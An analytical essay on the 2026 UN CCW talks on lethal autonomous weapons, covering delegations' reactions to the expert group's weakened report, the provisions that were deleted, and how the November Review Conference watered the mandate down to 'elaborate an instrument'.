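In den Bosch called the report a "monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript of Tuesday's meeting. He argued that no delegation had got the outcome it preferred and that each felt it had made hard concessions. He did not regard the concessions as losses, because the work would go on, and he thought the parties could now continue it from a stronger position than ever before.

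He did not mention the deletions or the last night, and had little reason to when presenting three years of his own work. His remark about concessions is true but omits how unevenly the delegations shared them. The United States seems to have accepted a "must" on legal reviews after asking to drop it, whereas Brazil lost a prohibition and several safeguards. Germany defended the result more candidly. Its delegate would have liked more in the text but, after a few nights' rest, considered it excellent given how much could have derailed the talks.

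The United States said everyone should be proud of the report and singled out two advances. The group had agreed on a definition, which it had long failed to do, partly because the technology kept changing and a definition can easily cover too much or too little. It had also explained why compliance with humanitarian law requires control and human judgement, and how the two relate. The American delegate said the group had not had enough time to agree on other topics, including how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, and when and how states should review modified ones.

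Lack of time is only part of the explanation. The 3 September draft already contained a provision on modified weapons, and the United States asked to drop it that afternoon. More time might have produced wording that Washington could accept, so the statement isn't false, but it leaves out the US objection.

Russia welcomed the report too, and hoped the Review Conference would endorse it. Its legal position had not changed. It holds that international law applies in full to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions as a precaution. It considers human control important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide the forms and methods. It also sees "big advantages" in autonomous weapons that can reduce harm in war, presumably because it expects them to be more accurate.

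A practical argument for leaving the method of control to states is that a ship's defence system with seconds to stop a missile cannot work under the same kind of control as a drone that searches for an hour. Armies also differ in their training and equipment. But Austria warned in its statement that without legal clarity, states will develop a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. A requirement of control rules out very little if each government both chooses the method and judges whether it is good enough.

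India was the most enthusiastic of the governments sceptical of a treaty. It called the elements a strong and carefully balanced foundation that built on the eleven guiding principles and made them more concrete. It had also praised the two-tier approach the day before, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting. But it does not want a future framework to stigmatise new technologies or hold back legitimate research, and it pointed out that states face different security situations.

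Both camps had tactical reasons to praise the report, so the praise is poor evidence of what delegations thought of the text. Governments that want to keep the subject in the CCW could cite it as proof that the convention works, and Israel called it the most recent example of why the CCW is the right forum. Governments that want a treaty needed it to look good enough to negotiate from. Norway listed what was missing but called the elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. A harsher verdict would have weakened its own demand for a treaty.

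### The complaints

Austria came closest to describing a conflict. Its delegate blamed a few delegations for last-minute changes, many of which he called "partly fundamental", and said the outcome was well below Austria's expectations. In the same statement, he called the common understanding "no minor feat" and a solid basis for negotiations.

Austria wants a treaty, so it had a reason to make the cuts look illegitimate. But it made the complaint in front of delegations that had taken part in the talks, and nobody contradicted it. The United States spoke later that morning without responding. Russia spoke a second time, after all the critics, to oppose adding two topics to the agenda, gender and explosive weapons in populated areas. Diplomats often ignore criticism that names no one, so their silence proves little, but a government that thought the accusation was false could easily have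 said so.

Switzerland regretted that the report lacked elements it considers central to a future instrument. Five days earlier it had described the 3 September draft as the minimum it needed. The adopted text contained less, yet Switzerland called it a positive development and a success for multilateralism. It may have done so partly because a Swiss ambassador had just become president-designate of the Review Conference and needed every party's cooperation.

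Panama was blunter, complaining on Monday that parties were using consensus as a veto and blaming ten years without negotiations on the lack of political will of "certain high contracting parties". On Tuesday it said the report had very important gaps, among them practical guidance on human judgement, ethical considerations and elements that would have protected the victims of war. Its delegate added that the report's elements are not binding and that nobody may interpret them in a way that conflicts with existing obligations, especially the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

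This reservation could matter if a government's lawyer later argues that the CCW parties considered a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects and decided against it, so no such ban exists. Other lawyers could answer that Panama said at the time that the report left existing law untouched. They could also cite Brazil's statement, which described the missing prohibition as an obligation that already follows from humanitarian law.

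Colombia and Ireland tried to protect another part of the result, in den Bosch's explanation of the definition, which he had read out on Friday afternoon. They treated it as part of the basis for future work. The United States praised the definition without mentioning his explanation. If negotiators take up the definition without the explanation, they may have to argue again about whether a drone that looks for "tanks" counts as an autonomous weapon.

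Campaigners spoke more freely outside the meeting than in it. The Express Tribune reported that Stop Killer Robots had openly blamed the United States, Russia and their allies. At the Preparatory Committee, Russia repeated its condition from the previous week that non-governmental organisations must not accuse any party. Among the organisations that spoke on Tuesday, Maat for Peace expressed concern about the omissions and the International Humanitarian Law Youth Initiative warned against consensus that rolls back earlier progress, but neither blamed a particular government. Given Russia's condition, this does not show that they held nobody responsible.

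The ICRC called the report a missed opportunity but "far from a dead end". It welcomed the statement that people cannot transfer accountability for the use of these weapons to a machine, a point it had argued for many years. It worried most that governments might now start the same discussion again. Its delegate therefore used a dozen synonyms for "finished" to describe the group's mandate, and concluded that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument that the elements were meant for.

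### One report, several next steps

Governments used the same report to argue for quite different mandates. The table groups the 26 parties by what they asked for on Tuesday.

| Next step | Parties | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate to negotiate an instrument | Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland | The group has finished its task, and more discussion would repeat the last ten years |
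| An ambitious mandate, with flexibility to reach consensus | France, Peru | Parties disagree about the nature of an instrument |
| More detailed expert work | United States, Singapore | Legal and technical questions remain open |
| Further discussion in the group | Russia, India | Russia: existing law is enough; India: the technology is still changing |
| A new mandate acceptable to all, without specifying negotiations | Britain, China, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain | The consensus and the CCW's central role are worth preserving |

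The United States had the most detailed plan. It wanted a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups for particular legal or technical issues, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. It said such resources would be necessary "regardless of the words of a future mandate". Panama, by contrast, proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if the parties merely renewed the old mandate.

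The American plan makes sense if experts disagree because they have not studied the questions closely enough. Austria thinks this explanation is wrong and argued that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Delegations had discussed many of the contested provisions for years, which supports Austria's view, although the exact wording of some was only days old.

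Singapore made the best case against hurrying. It accepted that many see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but argued that a premature one would not meet that standard, because a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out.

### Should the text use terms that the law does not?

The American objections to the 3 September draft relied on the difference between existing law and provisions that go beyond it, which most lawyers would accept. When a document mixes the two, readers can mistake one for the other. If it says that a weapon must respect distinction, proportionality and predictability, one reader may conclude that predictability is a rule of law for which a commander can stand trial, and another may conclude that distinction is only good practice.

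The meaning of the terms was also unsettled. On Wednesday 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. The question is reasonable, because a weapon might behave as expected in 99 of 100 tests in a desert but in 80 of 100 in a town, and an army cannot tell from the word "predictable" whether it may use the weapon in either place. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, though engineers and governments use them widely.

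Supporters of the provision replied that humanitarian law depends on predictability even where it does not use the word. Utrecht University's speaker described predictability as an "implicit operational necessity", because commanders cannot judge proportionality or take precautions without foreseeing the effects of an attack. Pakistan similarly defended traceability as a condition for holding anyone accountable.

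The ICRC went further in its August working paper, arguing that the provision on these terms and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects together put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The general rule forbids an army to use a weapon that it cannot direct at a military objective. With the technical terms, the people who build and test the weapon would have known what to look for.

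These replies show that the concepts belong in such a text, but they do not make the terms more precise. Better wording could have done that. The paragraph already said "should", and adding a sentence to explain that the measures support compliance but are not themselves legal requirements would have met the American test. Utrecht University's proposal to write the substance into other paragraphs would also have met it. The argument about legal accuracy therefore supports revising the paragraph much more than deleting it.

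The United States also applied this argument selectively. It praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment", which is not a term of the Geneva Conventions either, and it wanted the words "with lethal force" in the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama objected on the opening day that limiting the text to weapons that kill would reinterpret the law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. In fairness, a definition only determines what a text covers and imposes no duty, and South Korea pointed out that lethality was part of the group's mandate. But the comparison suggests that American lawyers could accept terms from outside the law when they were content with the consequences. They probably disliked "predictable" and "traceable" because of what an army would have to do to meet those requirements.

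### Can a reference to "international law" bring in treaties a state never joined?

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the words "international law" in a report cannot directly subject Türkiye or the United States to the rules of Additional Protocol I, which neither has joined. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate raised the general problem on the morning of 3 September, when he noted that the parties belong to different treaties. In den Bosch, who is a lawyer, agreed that the text had to get this right but warned against overdoing it ("pas trop de zèle").

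Governments outside a treaty have a better argument about indirect effects. At the request of several states, in den Bosch had matched the paragraph on legal reviews to the exact wording of Article 36 of the protocol, as he explained in another UN transcript. Customary law develops partly from what states say they are obliged to do, so if the parties had adopted that wording with "must", lawyers could have cited the text as evidence that all 128 accepted the duty, including those that had never joined the protocol.

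Ukraine practically confirmed this worry on Wednesday. Its delegate called the review of new weapons an emerging standard of international law and said that adopting the paragraph might help that standard develop, whatever kind of instrument contained the paragraph. Ukraine meant this as a point in the paragraph's favor, but it gave governments that do not want a duty to review new weapons a reason to object.

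Ukraine also answered the narrower complaint well, saying that some states outside the protocol review their weapons effectively while some parties to it have no review procedure. A government can therefore support reviews without accepting the protocol. On Thursday the Chair also adjusted three paragraphs, on legal reviews, preventing violations and dealing with incidents, to reflect that states' obligations vary.

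A clause of this kind settles the direct question but does not entirely remove the risk that lawyers will later cite the text as evidence of customary international law. A government can reduce that risk by recording its own interpretation, as Türkiye did on the final afternoon.

But the argument about membership does not justify every change to the references to international law. The final report's phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" limits the situations that the text covers, which has nothing to do with who has joined which treaty. According to another UN transcript, Panama defended the wider wording in the debate on human control, arguing that humanitarian law is not the only branch of law that applies in armed conflict and citing human rights law and customary law as examples.

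Russia has less reason than the United States to worry about the language of Additional Protocol I. Russia is a party to it, and on Tuesday cited the protocol as one of the existing rules that, in its view, make new norms on explosive weapons unnecessary.

### Are ethical considerations a legal standard?

No government argued in public against the reference to ethics, so the case for deleting it has to be inferred from the American distinction between law and everything else. The case is fairly strong, because a court can examine whether a commander attacked civilians, but "ethical considerations" have no agreed content. One government may think it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, while another may think it wrong to send soldiers where a machine could go, or to hold back a more accurate weapon. Both could say they had paid due regard to ethics, so the clause would not have constrained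 either of them.

Cuba replied most directly, saying that no algorithm can replace the ethical obligations that states and people have in war. Austria called drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons a "legal, ethical, and moral imperative". In these statements, the two governments explain why ethics matters to a decision about such weapons, but not how anyone would check compliance.

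A better answer to the charge of vagueness is that the law of war already contains open-ended moral language. The CCW's own appeal to humanity and public conscience is no more definite than the deleted clause, and no party asks to remove it for being vague. The clause only required people to consider ethics and did not claim that ethics would decide the outcome. If every phrase in the report had to be as definite as a criminal statute, much of the rest would have to be deleted too.

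The ICRC's working paper turns an ethical concern into a rule by proposing a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or have a target profile that represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. It may attack civilians, or soldiers whom the law protects because they are wounded or trying to surrender. A sensor can recognise a human figure much more easily than it can detect that the person is surrendering. The ICRC also warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify such weapons.

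Lawyers could apply this ban without agreeing on any moral theory, because they would only have to determine what triggers the weapon. But the ban goes beyond existing law, as the ICRC acknowledges. It would also forbid using such a weapon to guard a stretch of front line that no civilian can reach, which some governments would consider lawful. A proposal like this had little chance under the consensus rule. The reference to ethical considerations would have required much less of governments, and it also failed.

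### Motives

A government may use a good legal argument because it is convenient, so evidence about its motives has to come from elsewhere. On Monday, Russia said the CCW should balance humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests, and complained that some countries and campaigners use humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans. These statements and its remark about the advantages of autonomous weapons show that Russia sees military value in them and distrusts the people who want to restrict them, but not which sentences Russia wanted to delete on the last night, or why.

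The basic American position predates the events of 2026. In May 2025 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had "not been convinced that existing law is insufficient", according to a report carried by Dawn. So the changes of that summer cannot explain why Washington resists new rules in general, though they could explain why it became less willing to compromise, as a senior diplomat told Reuters it had.

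In the March dispute over "human control", the United States reportedly offered "good faith human judgement and care" as a replacement. That wording covers a person's state of mind and conduct, but not whether the person can limit what the weapon does. An officer could study the available information, honestly expect a drone to attack only tanks, and launch it. If the drone then turned towards a row of tractors and nobody could stop it, the officer would have acted in good faith and with care but would have no control over the drone.

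The American phrase resembles the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and appropriate care from those who use the weapons. The directive does not make human control the standard. The simplest explanation is that American negotiators wanted the UN text to match rules their armed forces already followed. The final wording, "control and human judgment", included both sides' preferred terms, which may be why Washington praised it so warmly.

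But this explanation does not fit the removal of "reliable" and "traceable". The Pentagon adopted both words in 2020 among its ethical principles for AI, and the 2023 version of the directive refers to those principles. American forces already used terms that American diplomats wanted to keep out of the UN report. A government may accept a standard as internal policy, which it can change at any time, and still oppose its inclusion in an international text. That would be consistent with the American legal position, and it would also suit a government that expected to change the policy soon.

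The United States may have cut the UN text to make room for looser rules at home. President Trump's June order to update the directive set a 90-day deadline that fell between 30 August and 28 September, depending on the day he signed it, so American lawyers negotiated in Geneva just as their own rules were due to change. The order and its timing are documented, but the motive is inferred from them, and no official has confirmed it in the published reports. A less suspicious explanation is that the negotiators did not know their government's future policy and avoided any wording that might contradict it. The first explanation becomes more plausible if the new directive drops the requirements that disappeared from the UN draft, and the second if it keeps them.

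Both governments also have forces that could use such weapons. Armies have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, where Russia is fighting, and in Iran and the Gulf, where the United States has fought. Presumably, neither government wants rules that would restrict its own operations. At the Preparatory Committee, the State of Palestine's delegate also suggested a commercial motive, saying that developers test such technologies mainly on populations of the Global South, including Palestinians, and then market them as "battle-tested". The accusation came from a party to a conflict and did not concern the drafting on 4 September.

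Military use alone does not explain a government's position, though. Ukraine relies heavily on drones and is under more pressure than either the United States or Russia to field whatever works. Yet it defended the provision on predictability and reliability, wanted to keep the review of modified weapons, and asked for "must" instead of "should" in the paragraphs on bias. It may have hoped to embarrass Russia or to please European partners, but it argued on military grounds that any responsible commander would want predictable and reliable weapons.

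## What the November Review Conference did with the text

Many governments accepted the weakened report in September because they hoped to negotiate from it after the Review Conference, which met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of closed talks, the parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. They did not adopt a negotiating mandate, and they left open whether the instrument would be binding.

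### What the parties decided

Løvold, who quotes these words from the decision, works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty. The 2023 mandate asked only for elements of an instrument, and the parties now want the instrument itself. This is a real step, because the parties could draft elements without deciding what legal force the instrument would have, but they have to decide that to finish it. So far they have only postponed the decision.

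NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says countries have two years to suggest rules, which might be legally binding or optional. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, gives 2028 as the target. The work will probably stay with the expert group. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that a draft of the conference's final report approved estimated costs for the group in 2027 and put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of a 2028 meeting of the parties. The draft predates the decision, so the details may have changed.

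The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse its elements. Løvold, NPR and the AP do not mention whether the conference did so. Løvold complains that the planned instrument has "no clear content", which suggests that the decision does not require the drafters to follow the September text closely. An endorsement would give that text more political weight in the next round, but would not make it binding.

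The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the parties in Geneva agreed only on "an instrument". The choice of that noun was probably a larger concession than the choice of "elaborate".

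### From a protocol to an instrument

The week began with a dispute over who could speak. The day before the opening, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers, including the European Union, take the floor. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, and *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that the argument over observers disrupted the opening day. The advocacy group UNA-UK, cited by EconoTimes, said that Russia's objections had pushed the discussions into an informal format.

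Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement before the conference. According to Løvold, a clear majority early in the week backed a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year. Løvold does not specify which timetable the seven states had proposed.

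By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters put the number at about 100 (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in September, but those states supported negotiations based on the expert group's text. The November figures cover support for a binding instrument of any content, so the difference does not show that 22 governments changed their minds in ten weeks.

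The European Union asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" without insisting on a treaty, according to EconoTimes. NPR reports that the United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. Russia's foreign ministry considered it premature to develop any restrictions or bans.

The proposal for a protocol lost most of its content between Thursday evening and Saturday morning. Løvold reports the successive versions:

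| Time | Wording of the proposed mandate | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Starting point |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | The operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed |
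| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | New rules became a secondary aim |
| Friday night | A plain protocol at first; after that, an instrument in which some provisions would bind and others would not, "with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty became only the presumed result |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption was gone |
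| About 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No commitment on legal force |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, prohibitions or restrictions |

Reuters saw a draft on Friday that asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". This matches Løvold's description of that afternoon's proposal, so that stage has a second source, one with no stake in a treaty. Løvold is the only source for the versions after midnight, and he must have relied on people in the room. The AP and NPR confirm the result but not the steps that led to it.

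The "framework protocol" puzzled delegations, according to Løvold. The CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols, and nobody seemed to know what a framework within it would be. The phrase may have appealed to some negotiators because it was vague. Governments that wanted a treaty could point to the word "protocol", while others could expect a framework to contain few detailed obligations.

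The conference was due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday. That afternoon, one diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". Russia repeatedly took the floor to object and propose small amendments. At around 2 a.m. the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By about 3:30 both terms were gone, and at 4:30 the negotiators came out to announce the compromise.

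Russia's objection is hardest to explain as legal caution after the last concession. The mandate on offer by 2 a.m. would have let Russia negotiate for two years and then refuse a treaty, since it required consensus and did not specify the instrument's legal force. The objection makes more sense if Moscow did not want to concede that the subject was ready for negotiation. Løvold reports hallway talk that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. This is hearsay, but claiming to have no instructions would be useful even if untrue, because other delegations cannot persuade a diplomat who lacks the authority to agree.

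The supporters also weakened their own position. Brazil was one of the seven states behind the proposal for a binding agreement, but on Friday its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters that delegations could not leave "with empty hands" and that having no deal would be terrible. His concern was understandable, since a failed conference might have ended the CCW's work on the subject, but voicing it publicly made any threat to reject a weak text less believable.

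### Agreement or collapse

Accounts of the outcome differed sharply that weekend. The Swiss foreign ministry announced a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and called it a "significant step forward". Ziegler reproduces the ministry's statement next to a swissinfo report of a "minimal consensus". The AP wrote that efforts to set firm rules had stalled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described a watered-down agreement, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the UN had postponed the rules.

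These reports mostly agree on the facts. The parties adopted a decision, so the conference did not collapse, but it failed to start treaty negotiations, the focus of most attention. A journalist who compares the outcome with the proposed binding protocol will report a failure, though it is an agreement when compared with having no further mandate.

The verb "elaborate" made this easier. To elaborate a document means to work it out in detail, so the Swiss description of the work as drafting is fair. But no party has to accept a draft, and if the parties reached no agreement by 2028, two years of drafting would look much like the "more talks" in CNA's headline.

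The people judging the outcome also had interests in how it was seen. Switzerland's ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, so his government had reason to present the outcome as a success. Campaigners had worked for a treaty and needed governments to be dissatisfied enough to try another route. NPR quotes one who called the deal a "nothing burger". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Her superior, Secretary-General António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026 and leaves office at the end of the year.

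EconoTimes reported that the conference had ended with the mandate unresolved, but it published on Friday at 15:18 UTC, about twelve hours before the announcement. It relied on the draft final report, which recorded the adoption of a final declaration but not what would follow on autonomous weapons. UN secretariats usually prepare such drafts in advance, so the omission shows only that delegations were still negotiating.

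### How November differed from September

In both months, the parties worked under the same consensus rule and held the decisive talks in closed rooms after the official closing time. Both times, a text with broad support grew weaker by the hour, and its supporters eventually accepted it. Løvold makes the same comparison, reusing the Washington Post's phrase about a thousand paper cuts.

In September, delegations were bargaining over about twenty paragraphs on how armies should build and use autonomous weapons, and supporters who lost one still had the others. In November, nearly everything depended on one sentence about future work, so supporters could not trade one paragraph for another, and changing "negotiate" to "elaborate" affected the whole result.

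The reasons for secrecy differed too. In September the Chair had planned the informal consultations himself. In November, if UNA-UK is right, Russia's objections on the first day pushed the discussions into an informal format. Observers lost some of their access before delegations had started discussing the substance.

In September, several sources described American and Russian deletions together, and in the last public reading the United States objected to the provision on predictability and reliability more clearly than Russia did. In November, Russia was the more visible obstacle. It held up the agenda, kept proposing amendments on Friday and, according to Løvold, refused the last version that contained the word "negotiate". Advocacy groups told the AP that the obstruction came largely from Russia.

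The United States also opposed a treaty mandate, but it seems to have wanted a different result from Russia. It proposed a long process with a non-binding outcome, while Russia at first blocked agreement on an agenda. Because Washington wanted five years of talks, it had a use for a functioning expert group. This is consistent with their positions in September, when Washington asked for more sessions and subgroups and Moscow only wanted the discussion to continue.

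The published accounts do not show how far the two governments coordinated. Reuters reported that Russian and American delegates huddled around Thöni as the deadline approached, but they could have done so without a common plan. Løvold blames both countries in his headline and concludes that both got what they had sought, but in his account of the final hours he attributes the refusal at 2 a.m. to Russia alone. The United States may have been ready to accept the version Russia refused, or it may have let Russia object for both of them.

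The final terms were closer to the majority's wishes on timing than on substance. The United States had asked for five years, but the conference set two, as in the original proposal for a protocol. In return, supporters of the protocol gave it up. The trade was unequal because a deadline puts pressure on everyone who wants an agreement, while a party content with existing law can let 2028 pass without a result.

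The conference was a discouraging first test of the September report. Norway and Austria had accepted the cuts and still called the elements a basis for negotiations. The United States and Russia had also praised the report, but they opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty from it. The September concessions therefore did not lead to a negotiating mandate. They may still have prevented a worse outcome, because without an agreed report the mandate's opponents could have argued that the parties did not even share a definition.

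### Whether the deleted provisions can return

Any party can propose the deleted provisions again. The September report is not binding, and the published wording of the new mandate neither requires nor excludes any particular rule. Supporters of a ban can still argue for one, but they cannot cite the mandate as an instruction to include it, because the mandate omits the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

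Much will depend on which text the next chair uses as the first draft. If it is the September report, supporters will have to get each missing paragraph added. If it is the fuller text of 5 June, the objectors will have to ask for the same deletions again and explain them. They could still succeed under the consensus rule, but there would be two years left instead of a few hours, and smaller delegations would have time to consult their capitals and suggest alternatives.

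Some provisions will be hard to draft while the new instrument's legal force is undecided. In September the Chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling because he could not find a suitable verb. Drafters will face the same choice between "shall" and "should" without knowing whether they are writing a treaty. To restore that paragraph, the parties would probably have to settle the instrument's status first, or at least decide which parts will be binding.

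A mixed instrument, with a binding part that restates the law and a voluntary part that describes good practice in testing and record-keeping, could help with other provisions. The United States objected that terms such as "predictable" and "traceable" are not established law, and that objection carries less weight against an instrument of this kind. A government could, for example, recommend that armies store a drone's targeting data without accepting that a commander breaks the law if the data are lost. Supporters would get the substance back in a weaker form, and they would have to accept that some of it might stay voluntary.

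The prospects therefore differ from one provision to another:

- **Reviews of modified weapons** have perhaps the best chance. The United States said in September that the group had lacked time to agree on when and how to conduct them, so it has already accepted the subject as one for further work.
- **The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects** could return as a statement of existing law, which is how Brazil and the ICRC see it. Russia's refusal of the word "prohibitions" in the mandate is a bad sign, although it did accept "must not be used" in the September text.
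- **Ethical considerations** would fit most easily into a preamble, where they would impose no duty. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a moral problem that better technology cannot fix. A preamble could record that view, but it would not stop anyone from using such a weapon.
- **Predictability, reliability and traceability** will test the American explanation that these concepts needed more time. The drafters now have two years to define them. If the United States still wants them out once there are agreed definitions, lack of time was not the main obstacle.

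If a government objects to the duty itself, better drafting will not be enough. Supporters then need the objectors to fear what will happen without an agreement. After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere, and Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for the same. But both are campaigners, and a process outside the CCW needs governments to host and pay for it.

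States that want a binding instrument could also try to negotiate one inside the convention. Well over 65 states supported one in November, and 65 parties are enough to force a negotiating conference under Article 8. Such a conference could start from the June draft and restore every deleted paragraph in its working text. But the parties would still expect to adopt the resulting protocol by consensus, so supporters would have to use the threat of another forum to persuade Russia and the United States before the conference's last night.
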